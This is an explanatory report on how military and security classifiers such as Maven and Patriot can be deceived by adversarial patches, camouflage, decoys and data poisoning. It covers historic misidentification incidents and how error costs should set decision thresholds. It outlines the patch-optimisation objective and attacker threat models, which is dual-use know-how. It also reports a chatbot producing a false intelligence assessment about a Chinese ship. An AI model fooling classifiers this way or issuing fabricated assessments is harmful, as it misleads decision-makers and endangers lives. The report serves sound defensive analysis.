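# The cost of adversarial misclassification in defence and security AI, and what it requires of robustness

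## How military classifiers work and how they are deceived

Military and security organisations collect far more imagery and radar data than their staff can look at, so they use machine-learning models to sort it. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a radar return, to one of several classes, like tank, truck, bus or bare ground. A detector also locates each object in the scene. The older name for the military branch of this work is automatic target recognition. Most current systems are neural networks, which are models with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program tunes the parameters on labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels.

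The most prominent use is target recognition from the air, where models are used to find vehicles, buildings and weapons in camera and radar data from drones, aircraft and satellites. Air-defence units must decide whether an approaching object is hostile, friendly, civilian or a flock of birds, often from a radar track and a transponder's reply or lack of one. At airports and frontiers, screening software marks suspicious shapes in X-ray images of baggage and compares travellers' faces with their documents. In each case, someone being observed or screened may have a reason to make the model err.

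The best-documented military example is Maven Smart System, a US platform from Palantir that combines sensor data and helps commanders choose targets. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had over 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. Another official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. Both officials were promoting the system, and neither figure shows how many of the targets a classifier found first.

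### From the sensor to the decision

A drone's camera records a truck carrying a missile launcher as a grid of pixels. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from radio echoes gathered along a flight path, can record the same truck at night or through cloud. For radar images, the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides target recognition into detection, which picks out candidate regions in a large image, and classification, which names the object in each region. Many camera-based detectors do both in one pass.

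An object detector's standard output for each object is a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score (*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, 2026). The score usually runs from 0 to 1, but ordinary training does not guarantee that a score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance that the label is right.

The system then acts or raises an alarm if the score is above a decision threshold, typically about 0.5 according to *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026). If the truck scores 0.62, a box appears on an analyst's screen, but at 0.45 nothing appears and the analyst has no particular reason to look at that stretch of trees.

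*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports that the classifier's label appears in a yellow box on live drone or satellite video and that a human analyst validates it. The user can then select the target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result through the same sensors. Palantir says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

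Human reviewers can approve or reject only the detections that a classifier passes on to them. Militaries use classifiers because there is too much data for people to review. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, uses a scenario with the same limit. Models search camera, radar and signals data for a valuable enemy asset, another system fuses the results, and people review the positive detections.

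Other systems give humans a smaller role. Some air-defence weapons have modes that fire automatically once a track meets preset criteria, because an incoming missile allows only seconds to respond. The operator can stop an engagement but does not have to approve it. A baggage scanner's automatic response is milder, since its alarm only sends the bag to a searcher.

US doctrine divides the targeting sequence into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, Chen points out that a deceptive input can enter wherever a sensor collects data on the target, and that the resulting error carries into later steps. Chen also ran a wargame in which the attacking side failed to destroy an airfield disguised with an adversarial pattern. The simulation represented the disguise by lowering a detection coefficient from 1 to a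 random value between 0.1 and 0.9. The wargame therefore illustrates how a missed detection could affect a mission, but it did not test whether a real pattern would cause one.

### False alarms, misses and rare targets

A false positive occurs when the system reports a target or threat that is not there, or labels a harmless object hostile. A false negative occurs when it fails to report a real target or threat. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for the NATO-affiliated Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Alhajjar (2022) gives hypothetical cases of both: an autonomous weapon mistakes friendly combat vehicles for enemy ones, or a system mistakes an enemy fighter for a bird. For a given model, moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and which does more harm depends on the use. A lower threshold detects more launchers but also mistakes more milk lorries for launchers.

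The number of false alarms also depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that really are targets or threats. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass under the drone and ten of them carry launchers. A detector that finds nine of the ten and mislabels 1 per cent of the other vehicles as launchers raises about 109 alarms, of which roughly 100 are false. The same detector would raise no false alarms over a column in which every vehicle carried a launcher.

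### Accident, ordinary deception and optimised inputs

A classifier may mislabel a truck at the edge of a wood by accident, because of a conventional deception, or because someone has optimised the input against the model. The analyst sees the same wrong label in each case, but the remedies differ, and evidence about one cause does not apply to the others.

Fog, dust, foliage or an odd viewing angle can cause a classifier to make mistakes without any action by an opponent. Radar images have further sources of error, such as speckle (a grainy noise) and layover (tall objects appear to lean towards the radar). A more general cause is unfamiliar data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call data out-of-distribution when it comes from a different time, and possibly from different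 conditions or a different place, than the training data.

Military users meet this problem constantly because most public training data is civilian. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) examined how far public models and data sets could serve a military task. Its newly collected test images showed people and vehicles from the air and from the ground, some of them small or partly hidden. The researchers had to merge cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single "vehicle" class to score models trained on civilian data. The test therefore could not measure whether those models could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, which is the distinction a targeting system needs most.

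Ordinary deception is much older than computers and requires no knowledge of the model. A tarpaulin over a launcher, for example, hides it from most detectors and most human observers. Zhang and colleagues sort these methods by their effect on the model: camouflage and concealment push towards false negatives, decoys towards false positives. Decoys used in large numbers can also take up reviewers' time with false detections, and the defender may end up ignoring the system. Radar jamming is also ordinary deception, although *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* lists it with optimised inputs under external interference.

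An adversarial example is an input deliberately optimised to make a model misclassify it. The attacker uses the real model or a stand-in to calculate gradients, the rates at which the output changes with small changes to the input. The attacker then alters the input in the direction that increases the error, usually repeating the step many times. To a person, the result may look like faint noise or like nothing in particular.

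The early attacks adjusted every pixel in an image. Zhang and colleagues object that an enemy can hardly do that to a remote sensor without first breaking into the network behind it, and an intruder with that much access could launch more destructive attacks. An adversarial patch requires no such access. The attacker places a printed or painted pattern in the scene, for example on the roof of a truck, and the camera captures it as part of the image.

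A patch has to work from many distances and angles, and the optimisation takes this into account. Let *x* be an image of the scene, *p* the patch, and *τ* one combination of scale, rotation, viewpoint and light. A function *A* inserts the patch into the image as a camera would record it under those conditions, and *s* is the detector's score for the truck. An attacker who wants to hide the truck looks for

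$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\,s(A(x,p,\tau))\,\big]$$

which is the patch that makes the score lowest on average over many images and viewing conditions. The attacker does not need to bring the score to zero. Anything below the threshold will do. In *ARMOR* (2026), a study of aerial vehicle detectors, a physical patch left an undefended model with a confidence of 0.01, against the usual threshold of 0.50.

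Alhajjar argues that machine-learning techniques were not designed to compete with intelligent opponents, and that military systems operate where the other side has the time and the control over the environment to prepare an attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US defence applications than academic research implies, because the attacker needs a great deal of knowledge and often has a cheaper and more effective alternative. The two positions are largely compatible, since an opponent with the motive and opportunity Alhajjar describes may still choose to cover a target with a tarpaulin. No publicly documented combat loss has been traced to an adversarial example, and most published attacks are laboratory results.

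An opponent can also corrupt a model before deployment by inserting or altering some of its training data, which researchers call data poisoning. This is a separate problem from deceiving a finished model, and it requires access to the supply of data rather than to the scene in front of the sensor.

### What the attacker is assumed to know

Any claim that a system resists or succumbs to attack depends on a threat model, a statement of the attacker's aim, knowledge, access and permitted changes to the input. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) provides a typical one. The attacker wants to lower the confidence of an aerial vehicle detector and can place printed patterns on or around the vehicle. The attacker also knows the detector's architecture, parameters and loss function (the measure of error that training minimises).

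This is a white-box attack, which requires full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. They may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs, or they may train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the same attack works on the target. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and justify white-box tests as a check against the worst-case adversary. A real opponent probably has partial knowledge of the model, perhaps from a captured drone or a good guess at the training data.

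Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a simple neural network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs of everyday objects and animals, and it classified 73 per cent of clean images correctly. They then tested attacks at five levels of knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge reduced accuracy to 8 per cent. One who had neither the architecture nor the training data, and who built a substitute model from scratch, still reduced it to 18 per cent. The three intermediate cases fell between 10 and 16 per cent. Secrecy therefore preserved only about ten percentage points of accuracy. These were digital attacks on a weak model that classified small, simple images, and the researchers warn that results will vary from case to case. They did not test physical attacks, such as a printed patch in rain.

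### Average accuracy and chosen inputs

Developers normally judge a classifier on a test set, which consists of labelled examples held back from training. The share it classifies correctly is its average accuracy. This figure is a sound forecast of later performance only if future inputs resemble the test set and occur in the same proportions. Variation caused by weather roughly meets that condition, but an opponent has every reason to present inputs that break it.

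The crudest way to deceive a classifier is to present it more often with the cases it gets wrong. A detector that finds every truck in the open but misses every truck under netting will score 95 per cent on a test set in which 5 per cent of the trucks have nets. If the enemy learns of the weakness and covers all its trucks, the detector will find none of them. The enemy needs no optimisation, or even a computer, to do this, and the 95 per cent was a correct measurement of performance on the test set.

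Optimised inputs pose a further problem because they may resemble nothing in the test set. The relevant test is the worst case, which is whether any change within the attacker's means would cause an error on a given image of the truck. A classifier can do well on average and badly in the worst case, as the fall from 73 to 8 per cent illustrates. The lower figure is a measure of robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under the attacks that were tried.

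The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note in their work on testing Air Force AI that environmental and adversarial effects can both degrade performance, and that tests on held-out data can serve as a defence against some attacks. These tests can reveal an attack that pushes measured performance below the required range, but the held-out data will not include a patch that the enemy has not yet printed. Robust accuracy, similarly, is only as informative as the attacks used to measure it. A tester who uses a weak attack will report a high figure, which a stronger attack within the same limits may lower.

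## What false identifications cost in war and security

The harm from a wrong label depends on how people and weapons respond to it. A baggage scanner that mistakes a laptop for a bomb delays a traveller by a few minutes, but an air-defence battery that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile may kill the crew within a minute. Each mistake is one false positive and lowers average accuracy by the same amount.

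The best accounts of the harm from false identifications come from official inquiries into accidents that predate modern neural networks. The weapons used fixed rules to process radar tracks, and none of the investigators reported an attack on the software. The inquiries are still useful because they trace the steps from a wrong identification to a launch, and a wrong label from a neural network could lead to a launch in much the same way.

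### Friendly aircraft and an airliner

On 23 March 2003, in the first week of the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles, and its software classifies radar tracks by features such as speed and flight path. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The criteria for this classification were broad because they covered missiles from many countries. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and matched to the threat from Iraq.

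The battery also sent a coded radio query to the Tornado's transponder but got no reply. The Patriot crew then had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence. They had trained to recognise generic threats rather than spot false alarms. Part of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they could get little help from other units.

A day later, a US F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to his aircraft, and he fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. The strike hurt nobody. On 2 April, a Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles shot it down, killing the pilot.

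The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Patriot units had engaged nine ballistic missiles during the invasion, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. The panel noted that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, which never came. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, batteries had potentially millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen at least once, the same base-rate problem as in the drone example.

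The US Navy's deadliest false positive in identifying a target happened on 3 July 1988. The cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, and the captain ordered two missiles fired, killing all 290 people aboard the airliner.

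Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But one operator reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still querying the area around the airport, which military aircraft also used. Other crew members reported a descent that does not appear in the recordings. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how they read their displays. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

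Software mislabelled the Tornado and people accepted the label, whereas the crew of the Vincennes misidentified the airliner themselves, although their software held the data to correct the mistake. A more accurate classifier might have saved the Tornado, but it would have helped the airliner only if somebody had consulted and believed it.

### Attacks that get through

In May 1987, fourteen months before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the crew of another US warship in the Gulf, the frigate Stark, made the opposite mistake. They tracked an Iraqi Mirage jet but did not treat it as a threat, and its pilot launched two Exocet missiles that killed 37 sailors. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains need not wait for an attacker to fire first, and the Vincennes was operating under those rules. The airliner might have been shot down under the older rules too,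 but the sequence illustrates how commanders who have just suffered a false negative come under pressure to accept more false positives.

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile that a Patriot battery had failed to intercept hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 US soldiers. The General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, found in 1992 that a small timing error in the battery's software had grown over about 100 hours of continuous running. The software therefore searched for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky, found nothing and did not treat it as a target. That miss killed more than nine times as many people as Patriot's two fatal misidentifications in 2003, which is one reason why air defenders tolerate some risk of false alarms.

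Most misses are far harder to count. If a detector overlooks a launcher under a net, nobody learns of the error unless the launcher later fires or somebody finds it by other means. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but it suggests that ordinary nets and paint already cause automated detectors to miss many targets, even without patterns optimised to fool them.

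### The Minab school and the Chinese ship

Two reported errors from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran have drawn attention to AI. Neither clearly involved a classifier misidentifying a target, and there is no public evidence that either involved an attack on a model.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12, according to Military Times. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images showed that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two, sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website by the time of the strike.

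People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had drawn up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. CNN also reported that commanders had ignored a warning about the information's age, according to *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), a Russian-language article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

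AI's role is disputed. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame because they had supplied Maven with stale data. Slashdot's *Iran War Provides a Large-Scale Test For AI-Assisted Warfare* quotes a Bloomberg report in which a Central Command spokesman had said, more generally, that the AI tools used against Iran do not make targeting decisions. In September three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for investigations by inspectors general, citing public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures.

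If the reports about the data are right, the strike was a false positive caused by a database record that was presumably accurate when the building was part of the base. Even a classifier that resisted every adversarial pattern could have corrected the record only if someone had used it to check the site again.

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military in the spring, wrongly identifying cargo on a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to their four sources, an analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The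 analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that the report's standard format mattered because military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, learned how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation. One source said it "almost started a war".

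The story rests on anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. A Pentagon official neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning and is committed to rigorous verification (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

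A chatbot generates text, unlike the detectors that search drone video, but its task in this case was close to a classifier's because it had to assign the cargo to a category of goods. The error apparently passed through several people before anyone checked it. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that, according to one of CNN's sources, similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since the tools became common, but the source gave no count.

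### Why deliberate errors can cost more

A launcher that escapes detection does the same damage whether fog or a printed pattern hid it. If errors caused by an adversary are worse than accidental ones, it is because of which errors occur, how often they recur and how the defender reacts.

China's People's Liberation Army is teaching troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them, according to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025). The troops also learn to feed poisoned data to an opponent and to swamp its computers with noise. This training is good evidence of intent, but it does not show how well any of these methods works against a deployed model.

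An opponent can choose when a classifier fails. Suppose an air-defence classifier handles 100,000 tracks a year and gets 100 of them wrong at random. Most of those errors fall on quiet days, when the object is a bird or a light aircraft and someone has time to check. Now suppose an enemy causes five more errors, all involving its own missiles on the night of a raid. The annual error rate rises only from 0.1 to 0.105 per cent, which nobody would notice in the statistics, but those five errors may do more harm than the other 100 together. This follows without any experiment if the enemy can cause errors at will.

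Making a friendly tank look hostile is harder for an enemy than hiding its own truck. It can hide the truck by putting a pattern on it, but to get the tank misidentified it would have to place something on or near the tank, transmit false signals to the sensors, or break into the network that carries the data. Zhang and colleagues at RAND doubted that attackers would often have such access. There is therefore much less support for the fear that an enemy will steer a weapon onto its owner's troops than for the fear that it will hide its own forces.

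Adversaries can also repeat the errors they cause. Fog causes errors only until it lifts, but a unit can print the same deceptive pattern for every vehicle it owns. A trained network ordinarily gives the same output for the same input, so the weakness remains until someone changes the model or how people use it. However, inputs in the field are never exactly the same, so a pattern that worked once may not work again.

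Accidental errors can also recur. The Patriot incidents of 2003 happened within eleven days, without an opponent causing them, because the batteries shared the same software and similar procedures. An error can recur when its cause persists, and an attacker looks for such causes. How often it recurs then depends on how quickly the defender notices. Military Times cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. One person would presumably take longer to discover a pattern of errors, whatever the cause.

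Developers train a network once and install it on many machines with the same parameters, so an attacker who finds a pattern that fools one copy has found a weakness in the whole fleet. Suppose three human lookouts each miss one camouflaged truck in ten, and their mistakes are independent. All three will miss the same truck about once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Three copies of a model with the same miss rate, given the same image, will all miss the truck one time in ten. If the copies are on drones that view the truck from different angles, the rate would fall somewhere in between.

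Identical copies of a model fail on the same inputs, but it is less clear how much a real force depends on a single model. The reporting on the Chinese ship gives evidence both ways. Parts of the US government use different AI tools under different safety standards, which should limit shared errors. But a former senior official described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. An opinion article summarised in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* argues that agencies relying on the same underlying models may produce assessments that agree only because they share a mistake. The worry is reasonable, but the summary offers no data to support it.

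RAND's laboratory attacks with substitute models suggested that even different models can share weaknesses. A real attacker would need a realistic substitute, and public data can help. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) examined Zhousidun, a data set of Chinese origin that labels critical components on US and allied destroyers. They used it with open-source methods to replicate the kind of model a military might train. Outsiders can therefore study a substitute for an opponent's classifier, but the work does not show that China has deployed a model trained on this data, or that an attack on the substitute would work on the opponent's actual classifier.

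### Loss of trust and floods of false alarms

An attacker might also gain by making commanders give up a useful system. If troops believe the enemy can control what a detector reports, they may switch it off or ignore it, and so lose its correct detections too. A few visible failures could be enough, because nobody in the field can tell which of the other labels are correct. The three senators also warned, Gulf News reports, that false outputs could undermine confidence in US intelligence among the public and foreign partners.

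Events in 2026 have so far given this argument little support. Within weeks of the Minab strike, while members of Congress were asking about Maven's part in it, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a programme of record and pushed for its adoption across the armed services. Its use kept growing. Commanders who value a system may keep it after a very public failure, especially if they blame the failure on something else. An attack that repeatedly defeated the model itself might be harder to explain away, but there is no known case to check this against.

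Flooding a defender with false alarms is a much older tactic. On the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, US forces sent target drones and gliding decoys towards Iraqi air defences. Iraqi crews mistook them for real aircraft and switched on their radars to track them. US aircraft then fired anti-radiation missiles at the transmitters and destroyed radars.

The same method can exhaust ammunition and analysts' time. A battery that has 16 missiles loaded and fires two at each track has none left after eight decoys. In the earlier drone example, the detector raised 109 alarms, nine of them for real launchers. Analysts who have time to check 120 alarms before the launchers move can check them all. If the enemy sets out another 131 dummies that the detector also reports, there are 240 alarms, and analysts who check them in no particular order can expect to reach only four or five of the nine launchers,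 even though the detector reported all nine.

A decoy that resembles a launcher can cause all of this without an adversarial example. Optimised patterns might allow cheaper decoys, such as a printed sheet that a model labels as a launcher but a person can see is a sheet. An analyst would need only a glance to dismiss each one, so the enemy would need many more of them. It is well documented that dummies and decoys waste a defender's effort, but the idea that optimised patterns would do so better in the field remains a conjecture.

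### Whether a deceived classifier could cause escalation

The most serious consequence on the list is a war that neither side wanted. If a model wrongly reports an attack or a grave threat, commanders who believe they have only minutes or hours to act might use force without fully checking the report. The other side, knowing that it did nothing, could take this as unprovoked aggression and respond. Someone who manipulates the model could start the same sequence as an accidental error.

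The Chinese ship is the best recent evidence for the early steps. A false report led to military preparations within reach of a nuclear-armed state's vessel. According to Ynet, CNN's journalists judged that the boarding could have set off a serious escalation. An older parallel is the nuclear false alarm of November 1979, when data from a test scenario entered the live computers of NORAD, the North American air-defence command, and its screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off before officers checked the warning sensors directly and found no missiles, according to a 1980 review of false alerts by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater.

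In both cases someone checked in time, so neither shows what would have happened otherwise. The Vincennes case provides some evidence against the argument's later steps. The United States killed 290 people on a civilian flight during an armed clash with Iran, and no wider war followed. Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later. Even after a terrible mistake, states can avoid going to war when they have other reasons not to fight.

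The argument also depends on someone having a motive to manipulate the classifier. A government that wants to avoid a war has little reason to make an enemy's classifier report an attack. It has good reason to hide its own forces, but the resulting false negative does not by itself provoke anyone. A third party that would benefit from a war between two others has a clearer motive, as does a faction inside one of them, but either would need access to the right sensors or data at the right moment. The deception that Singer and Graham describe creates a subtler danger. If one side floods the other's systems with noise during a crisis merely to protect itself, the other may conclude that an attack is about to begin.

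In no documented case has a manipulated classifier caused an armed clash or come close to causing one. But the accidents show how much depends on having time for a second look. Officials stopped the boarding shortly before it was due to begin. Intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI is putting analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster, according to The Indian Express.

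## How costs set the threshold and the acceptable error rate

Shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting an enemy missile through seldom do equal harm. If a commander can estimate the harm from each error, even roughly, a short calculation gives the probability of a hostile target above which firing does less expected harm than holding fire. It also gives the error rates, including those under adversarial attack, at which a classifier stops being useful.

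### From costs to a threshold

When an air-defence system must either fire at a radar track or hold fire, a cost matrix lists the cost of each action for each thing the track might be. The simplest version sets the cost of a correct action at zero.

| Action | Track is hostile | Track is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0 | $C_{\text{FP}}$ |
| Hold fire | $C_{\text{FN}}$ | 0 |

Here $C_{\text{FP}}$ is the cost of a false positive (a wrongful shot) and $C_{\text{FN}}$ the cost of a false negative (a miss). Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile. A shot is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of firing is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{FP}}$. The expected cost of holding fire is $p\,C_{\text{FN}}$. Firing is cheaper when $(1-p)\,C_{\text{FP}} < p\,C_{\text{FN}}$, which rearranges to

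$$p > \frac{C_{\text{FP}}}{C_{\text{FP}} + C_{\text{FN}}}$$

*Misaligned by Design* (2025) credits this threshold to a 2001 paper by Charles Elkan on cost-sensitive learning.

If a wrongful shot costs 20 times as much as a miss, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. That might suit a battery operating among many friendly aircraft. If a miss costs four times as much as a wrongful shot, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20, which might suit a warship that expects a missile attack far from any civil air route. At 0.20, the ship will fire at some tracks that are almost four times as likely to be harmless as hostile.

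Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the units can be money, lives or an arbitrary scale. Even a correct shot uses up a missile, but planners can allow for that by entering only how much more each error costs than the correct action would have.

Every threshold also implies a cost ratio. The usual threshold of 0.5 is right only if a wrongful shot and a miss cost the same, so engineers who leave a detector at that setting are assuming that they do, even if nobody discussed it.

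With more than two classes there is no single threshold. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, a study from RAND, give the general form. If $C_{AB}$ is the cost of predicting class *A* when the truth is *B*, the expected cost of predicting *A* for an input *x* is

$$\mathcal{C}_A(x) = \sum_B C_{AB}\; p(B \mid x)$$

and the system picks the class for which this sum is smallest. That may not be the likeliest class. A vehicle that is 70 per cent likely to be a lorry and 30 per cent likely to be a missile launcher should get the label "launcher" if missing a launcher costs enough.

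### Rare targets

The probability in the rule depends on the base rate, as the number of false alarms did in the launcher example. Suppose a radar network follows 10,000 tracks, ten of them hostile, and a classifier raises an alarm for 95 per cent of the hostile tracks and 1 per cent of the rest. On average it will raise 9.5 true alarms and 99.9 false ones, so under 9 per cent of its alarms are true.

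An alarm from this classifier therefore does not justify a shot at either threshold. Firing at every alarm would cost less than never firing only if a miss cost more than ten times as much as a wrongful shot. Developers could instead reduce false alarms to an acceptable rate, which depends on both the costs and the base rate. The classifier now mislabels one harmless track in 100. To justify automatic firing, it could mislabel no more than about one in 21,000 at the 0.95 threshold, or about one in 260 at the 0.20 threshold.

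Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, worked through a fuller case for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the Pentagon. His imaginary air-defence system identified aircraft from a transponder query, a visual sighting, a sensor that recognises aircraft types, and reports over a data network. He chose the accuracy figures and costs for illustration. When nine aircraft in ten were friendly, "hostile" was the lowest-cost label only if the combined readings were at least 81 times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. Few combinations were that strong, and the system labelled only 13 per cent of the hostile aircraft "hostile".

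Ralston then raised the friendly share to 99 in 100, which he thought could happen after several days of a successful air campaign. On his figures, the required ratio rises to 891, but of the 54 combinations of readings, the one that points most strongly to an enemy reaches 270, so the rule with the lowest expected loss was never to engage. The Patriot batteries of 2003 faced a similar imbalance, but their procedures did not account for it.

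### Referral for another look

Most systems have a third choice, which is to ask for another look from a person or a second sensor. Let *r* be the cost of that look, including the delay, and assume for the moment that it always gives the right answer. Referral is cheaper than holding fire when $r < p\,C_{\text{FN}}$ and cheaper than firing when $r < (1-p)\,C_{\text{FP}}$. The system should therefore refer a track when

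$$\frac{r}{C_{\text{FN}}} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{C_{\text{FP}}}$$

Suppose a miss costs 1, a wrongful shot 20 and a second look 0.05. The system should then hold fire when the probability of a real target is below 0.05, fire when it is above 0.9975, and refer everything in between for a second look. An alarm that is 9 per cent likely to be real is now referred. Over the 10,000 tracks, firing at every alarm would cost about 2,000, and never firing would cost 10, because all ten real targets would be missed. Referring every alarm would cost about 6, which covers 109 second looks and an average of half a miss.

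*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves a version of this rule and applies it to predicting heart failure. In that example, the system gives an automatic "no" below 0.05 and an automatic "yes" at 0.8 or above, and refers the patients in between to manual review. The proof assumes reliable probabilities and error-free review, but real reviewers make mistakes.

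Referral can be worthwhile only if its cost, *r*, is below $C_{\text{FP}}C_{\text{FN}}/(C_{\text{FP}}+C_{\text{FN}})$. For the warship, where a miss costs four times as much as a wrongful shot, that limit is 0.8 times the cost of a wrongful shot. When a missile is seconds away, the delay may well cost more than that, leaving the crew to choose between firing and holding fire.

Designers can include referral in the cost matrix. *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* describes a matrix with an extra row for assigning a case to an "unknown" class. Ralston used three such labels between "hostile" and "friend": "unknown-assume enemy", "unknown evaluated" and "unknown-assume friend". Only "hostile" would generally lead to an engagement. In his first example, 65 per cent of the hostile aircraft ended up as "unknown-assume enemy", so they would be watched but not fired on.

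### What an attack does to the figures

Now suppose an opponent finds a way to disguise its aircraft or missiles, so that the classifier detects only 20 per cent of the ten hostile tracks but performs as before on the other 9,990.

| Measure | Before the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 99.00% | 98.92% |
| Expected misses | 0.5 | 8 |
| Expected false alarms | 99.9 | 99.9 |
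| Share of alarms that are real | 8.7% | 2.0% |

Overall accuracy falls by less than 0.1 percentage point, while expected misses rise sixteenfold. The operators would have trouble noticing the change, because alarms would fall from about 109 to 102, and false alarms alone would vary by about ten from one batch of tracks to the next.

With the costs used above, the attack also means the classifier is no longer worth using, because checking every alarm now costs about 13 and ignoring the classifier would cost 10. On these figures, the classifier has to detect at least 53 per cent of hostile tracks while under attack to be worth using. A real programme would have different costs and probably a better alternative than ignoring the classifier, but it could calculate its minimum detection rate in the same way.

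A requirement for "99 per cent accuracy" would account for none of this, since a model that never raised an alarm would score 99.9 per cent. Limiting only one type of error is no better. Ralston points out that a battery that never declares anything hostile will never shoot down its own side. A useful requirement therefore limits the miss rate and the false-positive rate separately, and sets each limit twice, once for ordinary conditions and once for attacks within a stated threat model.

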